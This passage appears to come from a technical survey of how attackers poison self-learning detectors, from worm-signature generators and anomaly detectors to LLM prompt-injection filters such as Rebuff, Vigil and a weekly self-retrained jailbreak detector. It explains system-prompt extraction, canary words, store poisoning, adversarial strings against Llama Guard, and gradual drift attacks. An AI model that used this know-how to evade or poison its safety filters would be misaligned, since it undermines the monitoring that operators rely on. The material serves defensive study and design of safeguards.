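Microsoft classed the attacks left open by the first patch as a "moderate" denial of service. In its reply to the last report, it defended its approach as "a good balance" between the risks and what customers expect. It had made several improvements, and customers could set Defender to take no automatic action. Kaspersky said the behaviour could not be classified as a security vulnerability. It said it planned some improvements, but it had released no fix by the 2024 presentation.

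Kaspersky's position is defensible in a narrow sense, because its scanner found a byte sequence it was meant to find. The database had also stored the name correctly, in the column for names. DenyHosts had misread a quoted message as a login error, which a better pattern fixed, but Kaspersky's scanner made no such misreading. The mistake was to delete a whole file because it contained that sequence, even though an outsider could supply the bytes and the rest of the file was valuable.

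A scanner that understood the database format could ignore the names column, since nothing runs its contents as a program. But it would have to confirm that the file really is a database, and the failed exemption shows how an attacker can imitate one. Limiting what the tool does after a match is more dependable. Fail2ban's bans expire, and the 2013 Apache flaw couldn't affect addresses on the operator's exception list. A scanner can raise an alert about a log or database and leave the file in place until a person reviews it.

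Write-only logging alone doesn't prevent the SafeBreach attacks, because an antivirus program on the log server can still read the log even when the prompt filter can't. If the filter encrypts each entry before sending it, as in the design described earlier, the signature never reaches the server's disk in readable form. But it becomes readable again when an auditor decrypts and saves the entries, so the auditor's computer needs the same restriction on automatic deletion.

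## Worm signature generators and anomaly detectors trained on recorded traffic

Fail2ban and Defender look for patterns that people wrote. From 2003 onwards, researchers built systems that derived patterns automatically by comparing recorded attacks. The main targets were worms, programs that spread from one vulnerable machine to the next without human help. A fast worm spreads faster than analysts can read logs and write rules, so a write-only design that relies on auditors to read the logs would do little against one. The designers therefore had a good reason to let a detector learn from its own records.

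### How Polygraph wrote a signature

Polymorphic worms are hard to catch with byte signatures because they encrypt or rearrange themselves differently in each copy. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) relies on the bytes that must stay the same for the attack to work, such as part of the memory address that steers the victim's program into the worm's code.

Polygraph first sorts recorded traffic into a suspicious pool and a harmless pool. The sorting can be crude. For example, a honeypot is a decoy machine that no legitimate user has reason to contact, so everything sent to it counts as suspicious. Polygraph then looks for strings of bytes that the suspicious items share, and combines them into one of three kinds of signature:

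- **Conjunction:** an input matches if it contains every string that all the suspicious items have in common.
- **Token subsequence:** the strings must also appear in a particular order.
- **Bayes:** each string gets a score based on how much more often it occurs in the suspicious pool than in the harmless one. An input matches if its total score passes a threshold, which Polygraph sets to keep false positives in the harmless pool below a chosen limit.

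In the notation used for the prompt filter, the signature is g(L), and attackers wrote most of the suspicious part of L.

### Real attacks as misleading examples

Harmless traffic in the suspicious pool is an obvious danger. Newsome, Karp and Song found in *Paragraph* (2006) that a worm could defeat their own system even assuming that every item in the pool was a real attack with the correct label.

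In one version, the worm carries 400 short strings that it doesn't need, and each copy includes any given string with a probability of 99.5%. After Polygraph has recorded 100 copies, about 242 of the strings have appeared in every one of them, so a conjunction signature requires all 242. A new copy contains them all only about 30% of the time, and the signature misses the other 70%. In general, with m unnecessary strings, a probability p of including each one, and s recorded copies, the expected false negative rate is

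1 − p^(m·p^s).

Newsome and colleagues tested this with a real web server exploit. They hid the strings in 800 bytes of padding that the exploit needed anyway, and the measured rates matched the formula.

A more aggressive worm puts all 400 strings in every copy, then drops one each time a new signature comes into use. Each signature stops working once the worm drops a string, and this continues until Polygraph has recorded 400 copies.

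The researchers simulated an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines, with Polygraph monitoring 1,000 network addresses. They favoured the defender by assuming that it recognised every sample and distributed new signatures instantly. An ordinary polymorphic worm infected 4,990 machines before Polygraph had the five samples they assumed it needed. The worm that left out one string at a time infected 330,000.

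The percentages depend on the algorithm. Hamsa, another signature generator from 2006, stops adding strings to a signature once it causes few enough false positives. It missed only 5% of copies of the worm under the settings that made Polygraph miss 70%. But any learner whose signatures require everything the recorded attacks have in common will also require whatever the attacker puts in all of them.

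Bayes signatures resisted both worms because the extra strings didn't occur in harmless traffic and didn't affect the threshold. Newsome and colleagues found a different attack, in which the worm borrows strings that occur together in a small share of legitimate requests, perhaps 5%, and each copy carries only some of those strings. The legitimate requests contain the full set, so they score higher than the worm. Polygraph must either block those requests or let every copy of the worm through, and recording more copies doesn't help.

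### Decoys that attack nothing

In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) instead exploited the crude sorting of traffic. Whenever their simulated worm sends a copy of itself, it also sends one or two decoys that resemble the copy but lack the bytes needed to break in. A honeypot records them all as suspicious.

Polygraph groups similar items before extracting conjunction and subsequence signatures, which gives it some protection against stray harmless traffic. The decoys exploit this grouping because each one shares random strings with its own copy of the worm. Polygraph therefore groups each decoy with that copy instead of grouping the worm's copies with each other, and the resulting signature describes a pair that will never occur again.

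The decoys also carry overlapping pieces of text that browsers often send, to mislead Bayes signatures. Polygraph scores each piece separately, so a harmless request containing the whole text is scored many times for one feature. In one test, the highest threshold that caught every copy of the worm also flagged 11.74% of harmless requests, and any higher threshold missed every copy.

Polygraph's software was not public, so Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. They ran the attack 45 times with one choice of browser text and 20 times with another, each time with five copies of the worm in the suspicious pool. The table gives the share of runs in which Polygraph failed to produce a useful signature:

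| Signature | One decoy per copy | Two decoys per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 65–73% | 89–95% |
| Token subsequence | 40–60% | 73–90% |
| Bayes | 90–100% | 100% |
| All three in the same run | 20–44% | 62–85% |

Polygraph's designers had reported that it could tolerate a suspicious pool that was 80% noise. One decoy per worm copy makes the pool 50% noise, and Perdisci and colleagues wrote that this could prevent useful signatures most of the time. Their results only partly support that, because an operator using all three kinds of signature would still have had a useful one in most runs unless each copy came with a second decoy.

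The defender could keep the decoys out by running each suspicious input against a closely monitored copy of the vulnerable program and discarding any that fail to break in. The worms in *Paragraph* would pass this test because all their copies are real attacks. Newsome and colleagues suggested using the monitoring to identify which bytes the break-in depends on, and building the signature only from those. That should work well for worms, but it's hard to see what would correspond to those bytes in a jailbreak, which an attacker can reword completely.

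A better pattern-matching algorithm can help only up to a point. According to the slides for *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) derived lower bounds on how quickly any algorithm that extracts patterns from samples can arrive at a correct signature when an adversary interferes.

### How far an attacker can move an average

Signature generators learn what attacks look like, while an anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and flags anything too different, so it can catch attacks nobody has seen before. Normal traffic changes over time, so the detector has to keep learning from new traffic, some of which may come from an attacker.

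A simple anomaly detector turns each input into a point in space, for example by counting short sequences of bytes. It keeps the mean of past points and flags any new point farther than a distance r from that mean. It updates the mean with each point it accepts.

Suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept a particular attack whose point lies farther than the permitted distance r from the mean. The best approach is to send harmless inputs exactly r from the current mean, in the direction of the attack. These are the farthest points the detector will accept, so each one moves the mean as far toward the attack as a single input can. The next input can then lie a little farther out.

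Let the mean start with n points. If the detector keeps every point, the attacker's k-th point is one of n + k and moves the mean by r/(n + k). After i such points, the mean has moved by

r·[1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i)] ≈ r·ln(1 + i/n).

If the detector instead gives every new point a weight of 1/n, so that the effective sample stays at n, each point moves the mean by r/n. The total is then r·i/n. With n = 1,000, the attacker needs roughly this many points:

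| Distance to move the mean | All points kept | Effective sample fixed at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18r | 197 | 180 |
| 2r | 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 5r | 147,400 | 5,000 |

Kloft and Laskov (2010) prove both formulas in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, with the logarithmic one as an upper bound. They credit Nelson and Joseph with the original analysis of the case where the detector keeps everything.

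The derivation assumes conditions that favor the attacker, who knows the mean at every moment, can construct an input for any chosen point, and sends all the traffic while the attack lasts. It also assumes that the detector never changes r and that nobody checks what it accepts. In practice, constructing the inputs is the hardest part because many points don't correspond to any valid web request, but Kloft and Laskov found workable approximations.

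The formula r·i/n also assumes that each new point replaces one at the current mean. If the detector discards its oldest point instead, the mean is easier to move, because the oldest points lie behind it and removing them pushes it farther forward. If the original points average out at the starting position, moving the mean by 2r takes only about 1,160 points. Kloft and Laskov treat the two rules as essentially equivalent, which is correct about the linear growth but understates how fast the mean moves when the oldest point is discarded.

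They also simulated a rule in which each new point replaces its nearest neighbour. The mean still moved steadily, and in spaces with many dimensions it moved even faster than under the fixed-weight rule. This happened even though the rule seems safer, since an attacker has trouble displacing points on the far side of the mean.

Because of the logarithm, keeping every point is a strong defence against distant attacks, but real attacks may be closer. Kloft and Laskov trained a detector on recorded web requests and found that 20 kinds of exploit lay only 0.06r to 0.18r outside its boundary. At 0.18r, keeping every point raises the number of points the attacker needs from 180 to 197, which hardly justifies a detector that adapts more and more slowly. In a separate test with 250 training requests and the nearest-neighbour rule, the attacker never had to replace more than 35% of the requests, which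 is fewer than 90.

### An attacker with part of the traffic

The outlook is better for the defender if ordinary users keep sending traffic during the attack. Let ν be the attacker's share of the points, and D the distance the mean has moved, measured in units of r. An attacking point moves the mean forward by 1/n. An ordinary point comes, on average, from the original centre, so it pulls the mean back by D/n. The two effects balance when

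ν = (1 − ν)·D, so D = ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can therefore move the mean by about 0.05r on average, however long the attack continues. With 10% the limit is 0.11r, and to move the mean by 2r the attacker would need to control two thirds of all traffic.

This result assumes that the detector accepts every ordinary point. But once the mean has moved, some ordinary points fall outside the boundary and no longer pull the mean back. Kloft and Laskov deal with this by limiting the false positive rate. If the rate exceeds a set level, the detector returns to an earlier, safe state and stops learning for a while. With a limit of 0.5%, the bound for an attacker with 5% of the traffic rises from 0.053r to 0.058r. The operator needs a reliable way to measure false positives. An attacker who can't get an exploit accepted may also still be able to make the detector stop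 learning.

For the 20 kinds of exploit, the theory predicts that an attacker needs between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. When the researchers simulated the attack for one exploit with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, it failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. Those shares would be hard to reach on a busy public website, but perhaps not on a small company's server at night.

### More complex detectors

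*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein et al., 2009) studies a detector for backbone networks, the high-capacity links that carry traffic between regions. The detector uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. It learns the usual pattern of traffic volumes across the links and flags volumes that don't fit. An attacker adds extra traffic to the route of a planned attack, in small amounts that grow with each round of retraining. The detector learns to treat large swings on that route as normal, so it misses the attack.

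The researchers' alternative finds the main directions using a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't affect much, and it sets its alarm threshold differently. Poisoning distorted this version far less than the original. Because it works by reducing the influence of unusual points, it offers less protection if the attacker can supply enough of the data to make those points common.

Neural network detectors in factories and power plants have the same problem. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2021), Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai attacked an autoencoder, a network that compresses sensor readings and then tries to reconstruct them. The detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction differs greatly from the original. The operator regularly retrains the network on readings that raised no alarm, because equipment and processes change over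 time.

The attacker controls one sensor and knows everything about the detector. The goal is to report a false water level later, so that a tank overflows or runs dry without an alarm. The attacker feeds in slightly false readings, waits for the detector to learn them, and then moves the readings closer to the planned values.

The researchers tried this on data from a small water treatment plant in Singapore, built for security research. They simulated seven attacks and counted poisoning samples, each a stretch of false readings. When the detector examined two consecutive readings at a time, the simpler of their two methods succeeded in all seven cases and needed 1 to 11 samples. With 30 readings at a time, it succeeded in six cases and needed 5 to 39. The more elaborate method, which calculates how each sample will change the trained network, succeeded in only four cases with 30 readings,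 though it had done better on artificial data.

Longer sequences made poisoning harder and only slightly lowered the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one measure, from 0.846 with single readings to 0.828 with 30. A lower alarm threshold also helped. The default was 0.2, but the researchers found that the detector could work at 0.05 without any false positives on the plant's data, so the attack was easy partly because the default was higher than necessary. On artificial data, one attack needed 62 samples when two detectors with different sequence lengths ran together, compared with 8 and 5 for the detectors separately.

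Kravchik and colleagues did not test the attack on the running plant, and their methods were too slow to use in real time. Many of the attacks on artificial data needed more poisoned data than the original training set contained, and ordinary changes in a process could undo poisoning that takes so long. The results do show that an attacker who controls a single sensor can poison this kind of detector, at least in simulation.

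### What still applies to newer detectors

The drift formulas are arithmetic, so they apply to any detector that flags points by their distance from a running mean, including one that uses a language model to turn prompts into points. The limit ν/(1 − ν) also applies to these detectors, as long as the centre of ordinary traffic stays fixed. If the attacker includes each string independently, the formula for unnecessary strings holds for any learner that requires every feature its examples share.

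Polygraph's failure rates and the sample counts for the water plant apply only to particular programs with particular settings, so they are not a sound basis for estimating how a current detector would perform. Neural networks have no comparably simple drift formula, so finding out how easily attackers can poison a classifier built on a language model requires experiments.

The result about the attacker's share is probably the most useful one for a prompt filter, because that share depends on which part of the log the detector learns from. In the earlier example of 10,000 prompts, the 100 attacks made up 1% of the traffic. If one attacker sent them all and the detector averaged every prompt, the attacker could move the mean by at most about 0.01r. If the detector instead averages only the 189 prompts it flagged, to learn what attacks look like, the attacker's share is 90 prompts, or 48%,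 and the limit rises to 0.91r. Even that limit constrains the attacker little, because they can raise their share by sending more obvious attacks.

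## Rebuff and Vigil: comparing new prompts with stored attacks

Rebuff and Vigil, two open-source prompt filters from 2023, store each recorded attack separately and compare every new prompt with the most similar ones. If a detector instead averages past attacks into one point, an attacker can move that point a little at a time. New traffic can't move an existing entry in Rebuff or Vigil, but one wrong entry can change verdicts as soon as the filter stores it.

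Neither tool was a finished product. Rebuff's documentation calls it a prototype, and in Help Net Security's *Vigil*, the tool's creator, Adam Swanda, describes it as more a demonstration of what is possible than a tool to use directly in production. Rebuff is no longer maintained. Cankurt's product review *Rebuff* reports that the security company Protect AI released the last version in January 2024 and archived the project on 16 May 2025. Vigil appears to be dormant. As of early 2025, its latest release dated from 31 December 2023, according to RepositoryStats, a site that tracks software projects. Other packages use the same design, including resk-llm-ts, according to its *Vector DB integration* documentation.

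### How the lookup works

Both filters use an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers called an *embedding* or vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so a reworded attack should end up close to the original. The filters measure closeness by cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |u| is the length of the vector u. The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows.

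Let e(x) be the embedding of a new prompt x, and let a₁, …, aₙ be the embeddings of the stored attacks. The score is the similarity to the nearest stored attack,

s(x) = max cos(e(x), aᵢ),

and the lookup flags the prompt if s(x) passes a threshold. In the notation used for the prompt filter, the stored embeddings are g(L).

*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) describes how the two tools apply this rule. Rebuff retrieves the 20 nearest entries and takes the highest similarity among them. Vigil checks whether any entry is within a set distance, where distance is roughly 1 minus similarity. Both results therefore depend only on the nearest entry.

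The default thresholds are far apart. *Performance Comparison of Early Prompt Injection Detection Solutions* (Gakh, 2024) gives a similarity of 0.9 for Rebuff and a distance of 0.4 for Vigil, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.6. Gakh found Vigil's setting too loose and halved the distance. Gakh and Bahsi later calculated the best threshold for each tool and got almost the same similarity for both, about 0.83.

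They also report that both defaults caused many false alarms. That fits Vigil, but it can't be right for Rebuff. Rebuff's lookup flagged only 0.7% of harmless prompts at a threshold of 0.83, and its higher default of 0.9 could not flag more.

Besides the lookup, Rebuff searches for known attack phrases and asks a language model to rate the prompt. Gakh and Bahsi tricked that model into rating harmless text they supplied instead of the attack, even when the model was GPT-4o. This trick doesn't work on the lookup because a similarity calculation doesn't follow instructions, but an attacker can still lower the similarity by changing the text of the attack.

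### What extra entries add

Gakh and Bahsi tested the lookups on 11,000 prompts that try to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer, and on 1,000 harmless prompts. They ran Rebuff's lookup with a published collection of attacks, and again after adding attacks in which lookalike symbols replace some of the letters. At the same threshold, it caught these shares:

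| Type of attack | Original store | Extended store |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for the system prompt | 91.4% | 92.7% |
| Lookalike symbols in place of letters | 71.8% | 99.7% |
| Long run of repeated characters before the request | 71.2% | 75.9% |

The new entries nearly eliminated misses for their own type of attack but helped much less with the others. Across all eleven types, with the best threshold for each store, the share of attacks caught rose from 87.5% to 93%, and the false positive rate stayed below 1%. This is close to a best case because the researchers knew which disguise the attacks would use and added examples of it.

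### What puts a prompt in the store

Rebuff automatically adds a prompt to its "attack vault", as its documentation calls it, when the prompt causes a *canary word* to leak. A canary word is a random string, eight characters long by default, that Rebuff puts in front of the system prompt. A normal answer would not contain this string, so if it appears, the chatbot has probably revealed its instructions. The function that checks for the leak also stores the prompt, which a developer could easily overlook because the function's name refers only to the check.

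A canary is better evidence than a detector's own verdict. It can reveal an attack that every other check missed, because it depends on what the chatbot did.

However, Rebuff's canary check as shipped caught between 0% and 1% of the leaks in Gakh and Bahsi's tests, depending on the type of attack, so the store would hardly have grown. They raised this to between 41% and 94% by telling the chatbot to include the secret word whenever someone asked for its instructions. The change also makes it easier for an attacker to trigger the canary on purpose.

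Vigil also has canary words, but it adds a prompt to its store automatically when enough of its checks agree. By default, the text patterns, the trained classifier and the lookup itself must all match. This is closer to self-training because Vigil's own verdicts determine what counts as an attack. Since the lookup has to match, each new entry must be close to an existing one, but it can then match prompts that were too far from the old entry. New entries can therefore get further and further from the original attacks.

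### One correct entry and one mistake

Suppose a furniture shop runs a chatbot behind a filter with a similarity threshold of 0.83. The filter's database contains one real attack, a request for the chatbot's system prompt. A customer asks the chatbot to repeat the instructions from the beginning, meaning the ones for assembling a bookcase. The chatbot misunderstands and recites its system prompt, including the canary word, so the filter stores the customer's prompt as an attack.

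The similarities in this table are invented:

| New prompt | Similarity to the real attack | Similarity to the customer's prompt | Verdict before the mistake | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real attack, reworded | 0.88 | 0.79 | Flagged | Flagged |
| A request to go through the bookcase steps again | 0.75 | 0.92 | Passed | Flagged |
| A question about fitting the drawers | 0.70 | 0.86 | Passed | Flagged |
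| A question about a delivery date | 0.62 | 0.66 | Passed | Passed |

Rebuff's default threshold of 0.9 would let the drawer question through but miss the reworded attack. Vigil's default would flag every prompt in the table even before the mistake.

One entry can cause many false alarms if it resembles a common question. In the earlier example, the detector wrongly flagged 99 of 9,900 harmless prompts a day. If another 2% of the harmless prompts are about assembling furniture and all of them match the customer's prompt, the filter flags 198 more, and the daily total of false alarms triples to 297.

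The way a filter combines its checks can limit this. In Gakh and Bahsi's tests, Rebuff flagged a prompt if any one check did, so a single bad entry was enough to get a harmless prompt flagged. Vigil's lookup counted only if the trained classifier agreed. At its recommended setting, that classifier flagged 5% of harmless prompts. If the same rate holds for questions about furniture, the bad entry would block about 10 prompts a day instead of 198. But Vigil as a whole caught only 83.8% of attacks, compared with 98.1% for Rebuff after the researchers had improved two of its checks. Gakh and Bahsi also object that Vigil's rule discards the classifier's result if the store has no similar entry, even though a classifier can recognise kinds of attack that nobody has recorded yet.

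### Poisoning the store on purpose

An attacker could produce the furniture shop's mistake deliberately. A leaked canary shows that a prompt caused a leak, but not which part of the prompt caused it. If the attacker adds a request for the system prompt to a long, ordinary question about bookcases, Rebuff may store an embedding close to those of other customers' questions about bookcases. If all customers share one database of embeddings, the attacker needs only a chatbot account, not access to the database.

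This risk is an inference from the tools' design. Gakh and Bahsi turned off automatic adding in both tools to keep it from affecting their results, so they didn't measure how the stores change under attack. Their figures for repeated characters show that irrelevant text can shift an embedding considerably, but they don't show that an attacker could shift it close enough to ordinary questions.

Adding entries can't directly help an attacker get past the lookup, because s(x) is a maximum and a new entry can't lower it. The counter of blocked prompts had the same advantage. But false positives can indirectly cause false negatives. An operator who gets many complaints may raise the threshold or switch the lookup off, and a store of limited size may discard real attacks to make room for new entries.

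### Denial of service through false positives

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) describes another way to make a safety filter refuse harmless requests. The researchers searched for short, innocuous-looking strings that push Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for classifying conversations as safe or unsafe, towards "unsafe". With full access to the model's weights, they found strings of about 30 characters that blocked over 97% of harmless requests. When they tried the same approach on GPT-4o without access to its weights, fewer than 16% of requests were refused.

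The string has to be in the victim's own requests. Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker can change the template that the victim's software adds to each prompt, for example by exploiting a software vulnerability or tricking the victim into installing a bad template. They also tried poisoning a model's training data. With 20 examples, they got GPT-3.5 to refuse 77.8% of harmless requests that contained a chosen trigger sentence, but GPT-4o refused only 12.5%.

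Poisoning an attack store would require less access, since the attacker would only have to send prompts. The effect would be narrower, because only prompts similar to the bad entry would be refused. It might also be harder to notice than a filter that blocks 97% of requests, since customers asking about one product could get refusals for weeks before anyone investigates.

*From Shield to Target* (2026) describes how an attacker can also deny service without causing false positives, by making a filter built on a language model spend too long analysing an input.

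### How a store differs from retraining

The alternative is to retrain a classifier on collected attacks. Retraining takes time and changes the model's weights, which can affect verdicts on prompts unlike any of the new examples. This may be useful because the classifier can learn something general about attacks, but it also makes the effect of a bad example hard to predict. A stored entry takes effect immediately and affects only prompts similar to it.

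Mistakes are also easier to trace in a store. The sample output in Vigil's *Security scanner for LLM prompts* lists the text of each stored attack that matched and its distance from the new prompt. An operator who sees a harmless question in that list knows what caused the false positive and can delete that entry. With a retrained classifier, finding the responsible example is much harder, and removing its influence generally means training again.

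If the store adds prompts automatically, deleting a bad entry may leave behind other prompts that were added partly because they matched it. In Vigil, such a match counts as one of the three votes needed to add a prompt.

### Safeguards for an attack store

The strongest safeguard is to require a person to approve each entry before the lookup uses it. New prompts would wait in a separate list that the filter can't read. The approved attacks would then be part of the release θ, and the filter would be as independent of its log as the write-only design requires. The reviewer could also trim a prompt to the part that caused the leak. In the bookcase attack, that would remove the ordinary question and keep the request for the system prompt.

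The team should compare each candidate entry with a fixed set of ordinary customer questions, because a reviewer can't tell from the text alone which harmless prompts the entry would block. If the entry matches any of the questions, the team should reject or shorten it.

Requiring approval for new entries gives up the store's main advantage, its speed. A reasonable compromise is to let a new entry take effect immediately, but only for a day and only against the account that sent the prompt. This stops the sender from repeating the attack with small changes, and a bad entry can't affect other customers while it waits for review.

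Approved entries should have an expiry date, because the shop's products and its customers' questions change. The filter shouldn't extend that date just because an entry keeps matching. An entry that wrongly blocks a popular question will match more often than most real attacks, so automatic renewal would preserve the worst mistakes. A reviewer should check that the recent matches were attacks before renewing an entry.

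The detector should record which stored entry caused each block and where each entry came from. Vigil's interface for adding texts already accepts details such as an author and a date. If the store adds prompts automatically, it should also record which earlier entries each new one matched. An operator who deletes a bad entry can then find and recheck the ones it helped to add. The person who typed the blocked prompt shouldn't see any of this, since the stored text may come from another customer and the match distances would help an attacker avoid a match.

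## JailbreaksOverTime: what a detector gains from retraining on logged prompts

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) makes a strong case for retraining a detector on its own verdicts, even though bad examples are harder to trace in a retrained classifier than in an attack store. The paper's detector retrained every week and missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, while a copy that never retrained missed about 4%. Nobody had to label prompts after the first month.

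### Ten months of dated jailbreaks

Measuring how a detector's performance changes over time requires dated attacks, and AI companies keep their traffic private. The researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, built a substitute dataset from public sources. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak templates and voted on them. Each template has a marked place where the user can insert different harmful requests. The researchers used 188 Internet Archive snapshots of the site to estimate each template's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) for every day, then simulated two kinds of user. Novices choose templates with a probability proportional to net votes, so they mostly pick well-known ones. Experienced users choose in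 proportion to how fast net votes are rising, so they pick templates that are gaining attention. The simulation draws ten templates a day, with an even chance of either kind of user for each draw, and pairs each template with a different harmful request.

The other 900 jailbreaks are real posts with real dates, mostly from Discord, Reddit and sites for sharing prompts. An earlier project, JailbreakHub, had collected them, but Piet and colleagues sorted the collection by hand because many entries were not reusable jailbreaks. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers checked 1,200 WildChat prompts that had drawn toxic answers from a test model and found 54 jailbreaks.

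The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks come from at most 76 templates, so the detector repeatedly receives the same texts with different requests inserted. Real users also copy jailbreaks, so the repetition isn't unrealistic, but it makes detection easier than if every attacker wrote a new one. The dates are also partly modeled, using votes on a website as a proxy for what people sent to chatbots.

### The weekly loop

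The detector is a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which the researchers trained to label a prompt before it reaches the chatbot. The loop works as follows:

1. People label all the prompts from the first month, and the researchers train the detector on them.
2. Over the next week, the detector labels each new prompt.
3. The researchers add that week's prompts to the training set and treat the detector's labels as correct.
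4. They train a new detector on the whole set and use it for the following week.

In the notation used for the prompt filter, let θₜ be the detector's weights in week t. The next weights, θₜ₊₁, come from training on the human-labelled month and every later prompt. Each later prompt x is labelled with the verdict f(x; θₛ) from the week s in which it arrived, and it keeps that label even if a newer detector would disagree.

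A detector can learn from its own labels because a new jailbreak often reuses parts of an old one. If the detector flags the new jailbreak because of the familiar parts, retraining teaches it the unfamiliar parts too, which can help it recognise a later jailbreak that has dropped the familiar ones. Vigil's store can expand in the same way to include attacks less similar to its original ones.

### What retraining gained

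The study's figures are easy to mix up because they come from different periods and different false positive rates. The last three columns give the share of jailbreaks that the detector missed:

| Period | False positive rate | Never retrained | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test period | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Whole test period | 1% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
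| Last month | 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.3% | – |
| Last month | 1% | 2.5% | 0.3% | – |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector's false negative rate rose gradually from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Across ten runs of the main comparison, its average was 4.2%, plus or minus about 2 percentage points. The exact gain from retraining is therefore uncertain, but even the low end of that range is far above the retrained detector's 0.3%.

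In JailbreaksOverTime, a detector trained on its own labels was as accurate as one trained on human labels. Self-training therefore saves a lot of labour on a real service, where Piet and colleagues consider it infeasible for people to label every prompt.

Human labels had the advantage of still working when the detector was retrained infrequently. In a separate test, the researchers started with one week of human-labelled prompts instead of a month and set the false positive rate at 0.3%. The detector missed 0.4% of jailbreaks when retrained on human labels every two months, compared with 0.2% when retrained weekly. This supports the write-only design, because on this data a reviewed release every month or two would have given nearly all the benefit, provided the auditors could keep up with the labelling. They would probably have to label a sample, whereas people labelled everything in the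 study's comparison.

### How a missed attack becomes a harmless example

Self-training has no step that corrects a wrong label. Suppose attackers start using a new template and send 100 copies a week, each with a different request. The current detector catches 40 and misses 60. The training set now contains 40 copies labeled "attack" and 60 nearly identical ones labeled "harmless".

As a simplification, assume that the retrained detector gives every copy the label that most of its examples carry. It then passes all 100 copies the next week, which adds 100 more harmless labels. If the original detector had caught 60 copies instead of 40, the same rule would have had the opposite result:

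| Caught in week 1 | Caught in week 2 | Labels after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 960 attack, 40 harmless |
| 40 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 40 attack, 960 harmless |

A real classifier wouldn't flip so cleanly, but the example shows how self-training can nearly eliminate misses in one case and make them permanent in another. A late correction may not help. If a reviewer notices the problem after ten weeks and relabels only the latest 100 copies, the training set still has 860 harmless labels and 140 attack labels, so the reviewer has to find and relabel the older copies too.

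Piet and colleagues didn't trace individual errors like this, but several variants of their experiment fit the pattern. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector missed these shares of jailbreaks:

| Variant | Never retrained | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week of human labels at the start | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| The same, retrained monthly | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
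| The same, retrained every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Retrained only on the least certain half of the prompts | 2.0% | 2.2% | – |
| Training only a final layer of the model | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| A model about a third of the size | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |

In five of the six variants, self-training did worse than leaving the detector unchanged. The researchers ran each variant only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. At the stricter false positive rate of 0.3%, however, the detector that started with one week of labels improved with weekly self-training, missing 2.7% of jailbreaks instead of 4.5%.

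The gap between self-labels and human labels is more informative because both kinds of retraining used the same prompts in the one-week test, so wrong labels probably explain most of the difference between 2.5% and 0.2%. The result for uncertain prompts supports this explanation, since a detector is most likely to mislabel the prompts it is least sure about.

An operator can't see this loss in the detector's own records, because they label every attack it missed as benign. Finding the missed attacks means reading prompts that the detector passed, which is slow when attacks are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 prompts a day, the detector passed 9,811, of which 10 were attacks, so a reviewer would have to read about 1,000 of the passed prompts, chosen at random, to find one attack.

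Positive labels are also less reliable when attacks are rare. Jailbreaks make up 17% of the JailbreaksOverTime data. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 20 of the harmless prompts and correctly flag nearly 3,900 jailbreaks, so almost all its attack labels would be correct. With the same error rates, about 9% of the attack labels would be wrong if 100 of 10,000 prompts were attacks, and about half would be wrong if only 10 were. Self-training worked in the study, but that doesn't guarantee it would work on an ordinary chatbot's traffic.

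### Slow drift and unaware attackers

Piet and colleagues say their result depends on several conditions. They studied handwritten jailbreaks that fit in a single message and work with many requests. They assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the detector or doesn't design prompts to get around it. Self-training also needs slow drift (gradual change in what people send), because last week's detector has to label this week's prompts correctly.

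The researchers tested a sudden change with GCG and AutoDAN, two attacks absent from the dataset that automatically search for text that makes a model comply. Of the prompts that got a harmful answer, the self-trained detector caught only 14% for GCG and 10% for AutoDAN. If an operator had kept the weekly loop running during such an attack, most of the successful prompts would have entered the next training set labeled harmless.

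JailbreaksOverTime states that self-training does not lead to "model poisoning" when drift is slow. The phrase seems to refer to the detector's own mistakes building up, not to deliberate interference. Slow change does not protect against a deliberate attacker, as the water plant simulations showed. An attacker who knows that a prompt filter retrains weekly on its own labels could keep sending wording that the filter barely passes until it learns to label that wording harmless. The attacker could also poison the jailbreaks that a defender collects.

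### Active monitoring

To find new kinds of jailbreak, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that ignores how a prompt is worded and tests what it does:

1. After the chatbot has answered a prompt, a moderation tool checks whether the answer is harmful. If it isn't, the process stops.
2. A language model separates the reusable part of the prompt from the specific harmful request.
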